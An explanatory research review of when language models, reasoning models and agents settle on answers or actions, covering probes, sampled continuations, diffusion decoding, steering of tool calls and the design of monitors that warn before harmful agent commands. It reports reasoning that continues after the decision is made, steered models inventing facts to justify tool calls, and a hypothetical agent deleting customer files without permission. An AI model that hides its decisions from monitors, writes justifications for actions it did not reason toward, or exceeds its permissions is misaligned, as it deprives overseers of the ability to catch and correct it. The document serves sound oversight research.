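| 33 | 2.9 | 95% | 2.3 | 91% |
| 42 | 5.0 | 99% | 5.0 | 99% |

In response A, the log-odds first reach 2 at token 24 and stay positive until the onset, so the lead is 43 − 24 = 19 tokens. They fall to 1.1 at token 30, but the definition allows this because "yes" is still ahead. In response B, the log-odds dip below zero at token 30 and don't get back above 2 until token 33, which shortens the lead by nine tokens, to 10.

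### What the leads for Qwen3-4B measure

Zhang and colleagues used three versions of the parity question and a question about whether one sum was larger than another. They also ran a replication with tighter control over the output format.

| Task | Correct answers | Mean onset | Mean lead, threshold 2 | Mean lead, threshold 8 | Mean lead, stricter run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100% | 43.1 | 17.4 | 13.7 | 3.5 |
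| Parity, reworded prompt | 100% | 53.8 | 19.7 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Parity, "affirmative" or "negative" | 100% | 41.3 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 4.2 |
| Comparing two sums | 84% | 36.6 | 31.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |

The log-odds track the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is right. Qwen3-4B got ten of the 64 comparisons wrong. In eight of these, it had settled on the wrong answer an average of about 19 tokens in advance, and in the other two its preference never settled.

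The parity leads are less impressive than they look because the parser waits for the verdict line, by which point the answer is already clear from the text. The line before the verdict contains "even" or "odd", and any reader can work out the answer from the total above that. In the basic parity task the median lead is 10 tokens, roughly the distance from the last digit of the total to the verdict. If the stricter run kept the same lines, its leads of about four tokens do not exceed the distance from "even" to "yes". The typical lead on parity may be close to zero when measured to the first sign of the answer that a human reader would notice. A better onset would be the first token at which a reader, or another model, can infer the answer from the text.

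Chance matches also inflate the mean. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that stops as soon as one answer reaches 88% and the last three available positions agree on it. On the parity tasks, this rule nearly always stopped within the first token or so and picked the eventual answer only 51% or 52% of the time. So Qwen3-4B initially favors one answer strongly, but this preference is unrelated to its eventual answer. The two match by chance about half the time, and if the preference also never reverses, the definition dates the commitment to the start of the response. A few such cases could explain why the mean lead is 17 tokens when the median is 10.

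Researchers can check for this by taking every response that strongly favours one answer at, say, token 5 and counting how many end in that answer. If only about half do, the early commitments are probably accidents.

The same stopping rule worked better on the comparison task, where it picked the eventual answer 95% of the time and the model's preference settled about six tokens into the response. You can often tell which of two sums is larger from the rough size of the numbers, whereas parity depends on the last digit of every number. That would explain why the model's preference settled so much sooner, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test it.

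Stopping rules can work if researchers tune them. In the stricter run, rules chosen on some responses predicted the eventual answer in 90% to 100% of the other responses. These rules also did not trigger until the model was between 35% and 75% of the way through its response. The model's progress is easy to judge in a fixed five-line template but much harder to judge in free text.

### Letting the model finish

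The other method is to cut the response off at some token and have the model complete it again. As with the carrot couplet, a rerun that always takes the most probable token can't show when the model committed to that text, because it reproduces the original from any starting point.

A single sampled rerun isn't much better. If 60% of continuations end in "yes", one rerun will agree with an original "yes" 60% of the time. The researcher needs to sample many continuations from each point, with the same settings as the original response. As in the umbrella couplet, the commitment point is the earliest position from which one outcome's share of the continuations stays above a chosen threshold.

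If the true share is p and the researcher draws n continuations, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

With 50 draws and a true share of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about plus or minus 11 points. At a true share of 50%, the margin is about 14 points. Even if all 50 continuations agree, as many as 6% of the model's possible continuations could still end differently, at 95% confidence.

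These errors matter more when the share has to stay above the threshold at every later position. Suppose the true share of continuations ending in "yes" is 85% at every position, and the threshold is 80%. With 50 draws per position, the measured share has a 12% chance of falling below the threshold at any given position, and a 92% chance of doing so at least once over 20 positions. A researcher who treats every dip as a real reversal will therefore usually put the commitment point too late, and should first confirm apparent reversals with fresh draws.

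If the true share of continuations ending in "yes" is 80% now, the average share after one more token, weighted by each token's probability, must also be 80%. *Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, 2026) proves the equivalent result for models that fill in text out of order, and the same argument works for models that write from left to right. A run with an 80% share for "yes" therefore has exactly a 20% chance of ending in another answer. Looking back only from the finished answer misses these cases, so it is worth reporting how many runs crossed the threshold for one outcome and then ended in another.

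Zhang and colleagues' log-odds measure what the model would output if it answered immediately, so they don't have this property. This is why an early preference of 88% could be right only half the time.

### Forks and anchors

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied the sampling method to GPT-3.5 one token at a time. They started from the model's most probable response. At each position t they considered every token w with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and drew 30 continuations from each. The outcome distribution at that position is

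oₜ = Σ p(w) oₜ,w, over the tokens w

where oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers after token w. They then used a statistical model to look for abrupt, lasting changes in oₜ.

In one response, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress. Until token 34, the most common final answer among its continuations was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia Sara", and almost every continuation after that gave her as the final answer. The model committed to this answer at the same token that revealed it, so the lead was zero. In a response to a word problem, the outcome depended on whether the model opened a bracket to add an unnecessary detail.

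Abrupt changes appeared in 63% of responses that joined the last letters of several names, 43% of answers to a broad knowledge test, and none of the responses about coin flips. As the paper describes it, the calculation weights each sampled continuation by its probability, even though likely continuations already turn up more often in the sample. Counting probability twice could let a few likely continuations dominate and make the changes look more sudden than they were.

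Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people differ from language models in how they respond to a wrong word. Someone who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel, but says "hole" by mistake, is unlikely to change the story to be about a hole. A language model might change it, which would mean it was not firmly committed to the hotel.

The method uses a lot of compute, at about a million tokens per response. Testing every tenth token, and then the tokens around each change, would use less, but it would miss a preference that reversed and recovered between two tested positions.

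Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, worked with whole sentences instead. They drew 100 continuations at each sentence of 20 responses that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model gave to hard mathematics problems. They treated the model as having converged once more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. With 100 continuations, at least 99 must agree, and 99 agreeing is compatible with a true share as low as 95%.

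They also interrupted the model at each sentence and made it answer immediately. Calculations changed these forced answers the most, but when the model was free to continue, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence. They measured that influence by comparing continuations that kept the sentence with ones where the model wrote something with a different meaning instead. Once the model has chosen its plan, a calculation may be bound to follow, so the outcome is already likely, but the model can't state the answer until it has done the calculation.

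### An answer fixed by the question

The same thing probably happens on the parity task. Qwen3-4B answered all 96 basic questions correctly, so nearly every continuation of the bare prompt would presumably end in the right verdict. Sampling would then put the commitment at or before the first token, more than 40 tokens ahead of the verdict, while the log-odds put it about 10 tokens ahead in a typical response. Both can be correct, because sampling measures when the outcome became practically certain and the log-odds measure when the model could give the verdict.

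I would hesitate to call the sampling result commitment at all, since the question left the model nothing to choose.

Researchers can identify these cases by sampling from the prompt alone. If one outcome is already above the threshold, the prompt has fixed it, and the case belongs in a separate group. Bogdan and colleagues avoided the problem by using only questions that their model got right between 25% and 75% of the time. But even on such questions, the model may be making arithmetic slips rather than choosing between answers, and the commitment point would then be the place where the slip occurs.

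A model has a choice to make only when the prompt allows several acceptable outcomes, such as the start of a story that could introduce any animal. Even then, a model that writes from left to right can't make a random choice and keep it hidden, because the randomness of sampling affects later text only through the tokens already written. Suppose someone asks the model to think of a number from one to ten without revealing it, and it replies "I have one in mind". Its hidden states depend only on the text so far, which is the same whichever number it later names. If sampled continuations from that point name several different numbers, the model hasn't picked one.

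### When a prediction is stable before the model writes it

A typical diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions, predicts a token for every blank at once, writes the predictions it is most confident about, and repeats. It can therefore write the answer at the end of a response before the explanation that precedes it. Papers on these models often call a token "committed" when the model writes it permanently, but that is different from the commitment point.

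In *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, Kim and Choi (2026) recorded both events in LaViDa, a diffusion model that answers questions about images. The model filled 128 positions in 64 steps. They counted a prediction as stable from the earliest recorded step after which it always matched the final answer.

| Questions | Answer stable at step | Answer written at step | Explanation still blank when the answer is stable |
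|---|---|---|---|
| Visual search | 6.4 | 23.7 | 89% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 0.9 | 7.6 | 98% |
| Science | 1.9 | 12.1 | 96% |
| Visual search, in blocks of 8 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 2% |

On the reasoning and science questions, the explanation was almost entirely blank at that point, whether the answer was right or wrong. As on the comparison task, the model was often heading for a wrong answer from early on.

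The last row shows how much the decoding procedure matters. With blocks of eight, the model had to finish each block before starting the next, and the recording didn't include the answer position until its block came up. The measured time is late partly because the researchers had no earlier predictions for that position. The model had also read much more of its own explanation by then. Kim and Choi leave the time undefined if the recorded predictions never settle on the final answer.

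Block length also complicates an earlier result. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, tested LLaDA-8B on school mathematics problems. The right answer had appeared by the halfway point in 24% of cases when the model kept its most confident predictions at each step, and in 97% when it kept random ones. But the confidence runs used blocks of 32 positions and the random runs used a single block of 256, so we can't attribute the whole difference to how the model chose which predictions to keep.

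Li and colleagues also recorded when the right answer first appeared, and only in responses that ended up correct. A model may not keep the right answer once it appears. *Time Is a Feature* (2025) found many questions that diffusion models answered correctly at an intermediate step and then got wrong.

Writing an answer early can stop a model from improving on it, as Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) showed in *Answer First, Reason Later* on 640 multiple-choice arithmetic problems. They reserved one position for the answer and stopped the model from filling it until about halfway through. For comparison, they delayed a word of the reasoning that the model would otherwise have written at about the same time as the answer. LLaDA-8B was 90.0% accurate when they delayed the answer and 87.5% accurate when they delayed the other word. For Dream-7B, the figures were 69.7% and 55.8%.

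Some newer diffusion models can revise tokens they have already written, which adds a third event, the last change to a token. In *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found that 98.7% of positions in one such model never changed after the first write. However, 69% of responses contained at least one change, and changing a single digit can change the answer.

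Zhou and colleagues apply the idea of commitment to a whole requirement, such as using certain keywords. They used a version of LLaDA with guidance, a technique that pushes each prediction further towards what the prompt asks for. They turned the guidance off at different points and let the model finish without it. The horizon for a prompt is the earliest tested point at which turning guidance off barely reduces the success rate, provided the same is true at every later point. At the median horizon, between 55% and 78% of positions were still blank, depending on the requirement, so the model could meet the requirement without further guidance before it had chosen most of the words.

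### Reporting a horizon

Zhou and colleagues' horizons varied much more between prompts than between kinds of requirement, which accounted for about 10% of the variation. A single average would therefore describe few of the prompts well. Yeom and colleagues found a similar mixture in LLaDA-8B on competition mathematics. When the model had 256 positions to fill, 4% of responses had less than a tenth of their reasoning written after the answer, compared with 57% when it had 1,024. The median changed because more responses moved into a second group, so a plot of all the prompts is far more informative than the median.

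The report should also give the lead at several thresholds. In Zhang and colleagues' main run, raising the threshold from 2 to 8 reduced the mean lead by a third on the comparison task but by only one token on one of the parity tasks.

Some prompts have no exact horizon, and dropping them or inventing a value distorts the result. Suppose that of ten 40-token responses, seven have leads of 3, 4, 4, 6, 9, 12 and 15 tokens, and in the other three the preference had already settled at the first token. We know only that those three leads are at least 40 tokens. The median of all ten is 10.5, but dropping the three cuts it to 6. The mean can't be calculated exactly because it depends on how far the three leads extend beyond 40. Zhou and colleagues treat the opposite case similarly. They tested no point beyond 60% of the way through, so they record prompts that still needed guidance there as unresolved.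 These made up between 4% and 49% of the prompts in twelve of their thirteen tasks, and all of the prompts in the other task. They exclude prompts that succeeded without guidance because those have no meaningful horizon.

They also use half the continuations to find the horizon and the other half to measure success there, because the earliest point that passes a test is often one where the draws happened to be favourable.

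Researchers should estimate uncertainty by resampling prompts, because neighbouring tokens in one response are nearly copies of each other. Zhang and colleagues' basic parity task has 4,137 token positions but only 96 responses. If the positions within each response were perfect copies, treating them as independent would make the margin of error more than six times too small. Zhang and colleagues instead repeatedly drew 96 whole responses at random, with replacement, and recalculated the mean lead each time. The middle 95% of these means ranged from 14.9 to 20.2 tokens. When each question has several responses, researchers should resample whole questions, as Zheng and colleagues do. By that standard, Bogdan and colleagues' 20 responses count as ten independent cases, because there was one correct and one incorrect response to each problem.

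## When reasoning models and agents settle on answers and actions

A reasoning model writes out its working, often for thousands of tokens, before it gives an answer. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, and may take dozens of steps to finish a task. Researchers have reported choices in both that settle hundreds of tokens or dozens of steps before they become visible. Probes can predict upcoming words only a few tokens ahead, so it isn't obvious what has settled in these cases.

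### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They cut off the reasoning in each response at the very start and again after every sentence. At each cut, they added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and recorded the model's most probable answer and its probability.

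The probability usually jumped instead of climbing steadily. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest rise from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. After it, the probability always stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

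Unlike the commitment point, this boundary exists in every response, even one where confidence rises smoothly, so the evidence for a sudden shift comes from the size of the jump and the stability afterwards. The researchers kept only responses where the model would have been wrong without reasoning, and where reasoning raised the probability of the right answer by at least 0.5. This filter removes questions that need no reasoning, but it also removes every response in which reasoning led the model from a right answer to a wrong one.

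One experiment tested whether the text after the boundary matters by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs if the changes came after the boundary and 61% if they came before. With 50% changed, it kept its answer in 72% of runs if the changes came after and 27% if they came before. The comparison is uneven because the model could still read an intact argument up to the boundary when the changes came after it, but had only the damaged argument when they came before. The model still uses the text after the boundary, since false numbers there changed its answer in 28% of runs at the higher rate.

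Scalena and colleagues also trained probes to detect the boundary from hidden states, so that a program could stop the reasoning there. This shortened the reasoning by up to 55%. The Gemma model on mathematics was one of the settings that reached 55%, but its probe fired before the boundary in 16% of responses and missed it in 25%. For gpt-oss-20b on the same problems, stopping at the first detection saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five detections in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. On logic puzzles, the probe saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

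### Comparing the hidden answer with the text

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) compared two signals at every step of reasoning, in nine open models on seven benchmarks. The signals were whether the model's hidden states gave the correct answer a probability above 30%, and whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. They agreed on 61.9% of steps.

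The researchers sorted the disagreements into overlapping types. In the most common type, at 58%, the hidden probability barely moved during the step, which they interpret as the model continuing to write after settling on its answer.

The other 38% of steps don't show that models had decided early. A 30% probability is a low bar for commitment, and a model that has settled on a wrong answer counts as uncommitted. The signals can also disagree in the opposite direction. The hidden probability can drop after a model has written its answer and moved on, because the answer may no longer be a likely next token. Only 1.4% of the flagged disagreements were cases where the hidden answer had locked in at least two steps before it appeared in the text, although this type may occur less often per response.

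Their interventions are more convincing. Cutting the reasoning off at a step where the probability barely moved gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged. Many of these steps therefore contribute little to the final answer, whatever the reason for the mismatch.

### Answers that probes can read before the reasoning

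In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They probed the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They evaluated the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random "yes" response than to a random "no" response. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

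AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Logical deduction was also where reasoning generally helped most, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. The answer was thus easiest to read in advance on tasks the model could do without reasoning.

A model may still change an answer that a probe can decode almost perfectly. On a task that involved spotting historical anachronisms, the probe's AUC was at least 0.988 for every model. But when Cox and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with a misleading argument, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

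In *Committed Before Reasoning* (July 2026), Jo studied a single question: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away? The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses and driving in 10. Longer reasoning rarely fixed the mistake, though nine of the ten right answers came with reasoning switched on.

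Jo then used a version of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to answer questions about hidden states. Jo gave it hidden states from just before the recommendation and asked whether the model would output "walk" or "drive". It answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings for unrelated prompts. It also answered "walk" for five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving, so Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that reasoning occasionally overrides it.

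A simpler explanation is that the version that reads the hidden states may be answering the car-wash question itself. Qwen3-8B nearly always outputs "walk", so a closely related model that recognises the question may do the same, regardless of what the first model has settled on. Using unrelated prompts as a control can't rule this out. A better control would use hidden states from the same question with an added sentence explaining that the car must be at the car wash.

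The reading also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Even with the recommendation's own tokens included, an open question about the coming answer identified "walk" in only 2 of 16 responses, compared with 11 when the question named both options. Jo calls the hidden-state evidence preliminary, which seems right given that it comes from one model and 22 responses.

### Early decisions to call a tool

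A tool call is a command that the model writes for another program to run, such as a weather lookup. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether probes could predict a tool call before the model wrote any reasoning. It used two small reasoning models and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, which include requests that the available tools can't handle.

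The probes' AUC was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark. They did worse about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered. In more than 80% of cases, the decision they decoded before the reasoning matched the one they decoded at its end.

High scores are unsurprising here, because the prompt often makes clear whether a tool fits the request. A classifier that saw only the request and the list of tools might do nearly as well. The researchers therefore also steered the models, using the average difference between the early hidden states for responses with and without a tool call. In their summary, steering changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases. The table gives the rates at the strongest setting, with 100 examples in each direction.

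| Model and benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A steering vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect depends on the steering direction. But Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models throughout the prompt and everything the models wrote. Their experiment therefore shows that this direction affects tool calls, but not that the models had decided before they began to reason. Cox and colleagues also steered throughout the response, so their result has the same limitation. Steering only the last token of the prompt would directly test whether the models had already decided by then.

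One result suggests that the reasoning contributes to the decision. On When2Call, steering induced a tool call in 62% of cases when Qwen3-4B reasoned first, but in only 29% when it didn't. If the decision were complete before the reasoning began, reasoning shouldn't make it so much easier to change.

The steered models often wrote reasons for the new decision. Qwen3-4B normally declined when asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, but under steering it set the volume to 100. Two other models judged tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. They agreed on how to classify 58 of the calls, and in 53 of those they found that Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to support the call.

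### Revisions, checks and easy questions

Later reasoning may still change a model's early answer. In many of the responses that Scalena and colleagues analysed, the model was confident in a different answer before the boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, those responses were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as settled only if it is correct at every later check. On algorithmic tasks, at most 19% of responses met this standard halfway through the reasoning, and at most 44% after 80% of it. Models could often give the correct answer from the prompt alone but then failed to give it partway through the reasoning. Settled wrong answers don't count under this standard, so the figures understate how many responses had settled on any answer.

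*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) offers a useful way to describe such changes. Let πₜ be the probability that the model is right if someone makes it answer at step t. The expected change from one more step is the drift:

bₜ = E[πₜ₊₁ − πₜ | the text so far]

If a model would be right 60% of the time if it answered now and 90% of the time when it finishes, the drift must be positive at some point in between. Drift can also be negative, which means further reasoning is expected to make the current answer worse. A forced answer can therefore look settled for several sentences while the model is still likely to change it for better or worse.

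Mistakes don't always start early either. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images. In about two-thirds of its errors, the wrong option didn't become the model's lasting top choice until the second half.

Later steps may also be checks. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, so a flat line after the commitment boundary doesn't show that the check was useless. If checking catches an error in one response out of 20, the checks in the other 19 will seem unnecessary. A researcher could plant an error before the boundary and let the model write the rest freely. If the model corrects the error more often than when it has to answer at once, the later steps are useful. Changing numbers in text the model has already written can't show this, because the model has no chance to write a new check.

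Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found some evidence that expressions of doubt are genuine. They counted the steps where DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in responses where a probe's confidence in the answer stayed at or above 90% throughout, and 4.5% in other responses. But changes in the probe's reading did not reliably coincide with those steps.

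Many of the earliest answers come early because the questions are easy. Boppana and colleagues compared their probe with another model that read only the reasoning and reported an answer once the text indicated one. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer from the start, well before the other model could. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved together. Their rates of improvement differed by 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science ones. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gap between easy and hard questions was smaller, with the rates differing by 0.435 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.227 on the science ones.

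Xu and colleagues used the same pattern to have Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning when a probe was confident within the first five tokens. The model skipped reasoning on 16% of commonsense questions and 12% of general-knowledge questions, but never on the digit-counting task. Average accuracy across all their tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. When the model skipped reasoning, the prompt had probably almost entirely determined the answer.

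On balance, models often settle on an answer well before they stop writing, even on questions that need reasoning. The evidence that they settle on one before they start writing comes mostly from questions they could have answered without reasoning.

### A settled answer and an open next sentence

Probes on a model's reasoning can usually predict only the next token or two, yet its answer may already be settled hundreds of tokens before the end. Both can be true because many different texts lead to the same answer.

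Suppose a model could write any of 20 next sentences, each with a probability of 5%. If it writes one of the first 19, it will go on to answer B 98% of the time. If it writes the 20th, which starts a new check, it will answer B only half the time. The overall probability of B is then 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 96%. The answer is nearly certain, even though anyone guessing the next sentence would be wrong 19 times out of 20.

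The opposite can also happen. In the digit-counting task that Xu and colleagues used, a probe can predict several upcoming tokens long before it can predict the answer. The same model can therefore have a long token-level horizon and a short answer-level one, or the reverse.

A model can settle on an answer without storing a plan for its explanation. The question remains in the text, so the model can arrive at the same leaning toward an answer again at every position while choosing its words a few at a time. Predicting the answer is also easier for a probe than predicting upcoming tokens, because it chooses among a handful of answers rather than tens of thousands of tokens.

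### Do coding agents plan their edits?

An agent makes many decisions in a row, so researchers can ask how early it settles on one action or how far ahead it prepares several. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies single decisions by forcing agents to choose an action at different points in their reasoning. The preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the agent also stated its choice explicitly in the text. In all but one of these, the preference had settled before the statement, with a median lead of 523 tokens. Preferences formed gradually, whereas Scalena and colleagues found sudden jumps.

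Even so, an agent's reasoning can determine what it does. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), two small Qwen models had to move files while obeying locks that changed over time. The researchers gave the agents reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different. The agents followed that reasoning even though it contradicted their own history.

Hidden traces of a written plan may not last long. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) measured such traces in an agent doing simulated household tasks and found that they became about four times weaker between the first action and the second. The horizon of about 25 steps reported in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) is therefore surprising.

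They recorded 22,714 runs in which two open models fixed problems in real software. After every edit, they checked the program for results such as whether it passed all its tests. They labeled each step with the result of the most recent edit. For each distance k, they trained a probe to predict the label k steps later from the agent's current hidden state. Their detailed lookahead figures are for Laguna-XS.2 on two benchmarks.

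| Steps ahead | AUC for passing all tests, SWE-Bench-Verified | AUC for passing all tests, SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues call this reach the agent's latent programming horizon. They take it to be about 25 steps, because AUC falls up to that point and then levels off slightly above chance.

However, the result in force 25 steps later may not come from a future edit. The median run had 52 steps and only two edits. If two edits fall at random among 52 steps, about 65% of ten-step stretches and 27% of 25-step stretches contain no edits. In those stretches, the probe can predict the later result just by detecting whether the current program works. The runs in the lookahead test were longer and may have had more edits, but the same problem applies to them.

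The probes could also be detecting how hard the task is. An agent is more likely to produce a working program when fixing a small bug in a familiar library than when handling a vague request in a huge codebase. Its hidden states could reflect this difficulty from the first step without containing anything about the edits to come. Difficulty doesn't change during a run, which would explain why the probes still beat chance 50 steps ahead. Silva and colleagues kept each task entirely in either the training or the test data, but the probes could still learn what hard tasks have in common. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out, because it destroys information about difficulty along with everything else.

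Their data could separate the two explanations, because they attempted up to ten runs of every task. For tasks with both successes and failures, a researcher could calculate

AUC within a task = P(the probe scores a successful run above a failed run of the same task)

A forecast based only on the task would score 0.5. To exclude results that carry over, the comparison should use runs whose programs are, at the same step, still failing and are then edited. A score clearly above 0.5 would show that the hidden states distinguish a run that is going well from one that isn't, though the difference might reflect useful information the agent has already found, such as the location of the bug.

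Evidence that the agent has a plan would have to be about the edit itself, such as which file it will change or how. Researchers could then test whether the agent uses that information by swapping hidden states between two runs of the same task while keeping the text the same. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show this. For now, the 25-step result seems to be better evidence of a forecast of success than of a plan for achieving it.

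### How much comes from small open models

Most of these results come from small or medium-sized open models. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, Li and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion, and Silva and colleagues used models with up to 35 billion. The exceptions are DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, both from 2025, which Boppana and colleagues studied.

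None of these studies measured commitment in the leading closed models of late 2026. Probing and steering require access to hidden states, so outside researchers can't use them on those models. They could sample continuations or force early answers only if a developer let them cut and resume the model's original reasoning. Jo first saw the car-wash mistake in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, but measured only Qwen3-8B. The closest test on a more recent closed model is Anthropic's couplet experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, which looked at a rhyme rather than an answer or action.

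On the same general-knowledge questions, Boppana and colleagues could predict the answer earlier in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in smaller models trained on its outputs. Early predictions were near chance for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, while results were similar across the models with 7 to 32 billion. A stronger model can probably answer more questions without reasoning, so it should settle early on more of them. But people also give stronger models harder work, and a comparison on fixed questions can't show how early a frontier model settles on an answer when the task is difficult for it.

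## What a horizon estimate can tell an overseer

Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a customer's files without permission. The company running it might want a warning before the command runs, a way to redirect the agent, or an explanation afterwards of what led to the deletion. These require different horizon estimates.

### Matching the estimate to the question

The company needs the decodable horizon to know how early a warning could come, because a monitor that reads hidden states can't raise a useful alarm before a probe can detect the coming action. This limit applies only to the kinds of probe that researchers have tried, and a better probe might detect the action sooner.

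Researchers credit a probe only with what it adds to a text-only predictor, but a company that just wants a warning can be less strict. If the wording of a request already makes a deletion likely, an alarm based on the wording is still useful and costs less than one that reads hidden states. Comparing the two shows whether reading hidden states is worth the extra expense.

The company needs to know the causal horizon to redirect the agent. If changing a hidden state 5 tokens before the command alters the action but changing one 30 tokens before does not, steering at the earlier position is probably a waste of effort, unless the company changes several positions together. Blocking the command is much simpler and doesn't require knowing the causal horizon, because a separate program can prevent it from running whatever the agent's hidden states contain.

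The commitment point is the most useful estimate for explaining an outcome. The reasoning written after that point may no longer decide the outcome, so an investigator should look for causes mainly in what came before. Nobody can identify the exact point until the response is finished, so it is better suited to investigating an incident than to preventing one.

The lead measures how long a monitor that reads only the text would have no evidence of the coming action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports a median lead of 523 tokens, or about ten seconds for an agent that writes 50 tokens a second. That is enough time for another model to check the action, but not for a person to do so.

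### Why most alarms can be false

An early warning is useful only if it is usually right, which is difficult when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agent writes 50 tokens a second and runs 100,000 commands a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. The company tests two detectors, one that reads the hidden state 200 tokens before each command and another that reads it 20 tokens before.

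| | Early detector | Late detector |
|---|---|---|
| Time left before the command | 4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Harmful commands caught | 60% | 90% |
| Harmless commands that set off an alarm | 5% | 1% |
| Correct alarms per day | 6 | 9 |
| False alarms per day | about 5,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 99.9% | 99.1% |

Write r for the share of commands that are harmful, d for the share of those that the detector catches, and f for the share of harmless commands that set it off. Then

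share of alarms that are false = f(1 − r) / (f(1 − r) + d·r)

With r at 0.0001, the harmless commands outnumber the harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate on them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. For half of the late detector's alarms to be correct, f would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless commands. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the company would need to test about 33,000 harmless commands without a false alarm. Many experiments on commitment use a few hundred or a few thousand examples, which is too few to show that a probe is this accurate.

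Requiring both detectors to fire would help. If their errors were independent, about 50 false alarms and five correct ones would remain each day, so about 90% of the alarms would be false. But both detectors read the same agent's hidden states, so a harmless command that looks suspicious at 200 tokens, such as clearing a temporary folder, will probably still look suspicious at 20. The real improvement would therefore be smaller.

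Common ways of scoring a detector don't account for how rare the bad cases are. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, multiplies the share of bad cases caught by the share of good cases passed. The late detector would score 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.89, whether one command in 10,000 were harmful or one in ten. At one in ten, only 9% of its alarms would be false. The score works for comparing models or monitors, but a company also has to estimate how often its own agents do something harmful.

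Whether 1,000 false alarms a day is too many depends on what each alarm triggers. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, mentions both automated safeguards and human review. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 83 hours a day. If an alarm only pauses the agent while another model reads the command, the company could probably tolerate 1,000 a day.

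### What changed in late 2026

Companies have mostly relied on reading what agents write and do. In late 2026, several organisations reported that this was becoming less dependable. AISI's primer defines monitorability as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that several properties that monitorability depends on were weakening in the models it tests before release. In the technical report on the same tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

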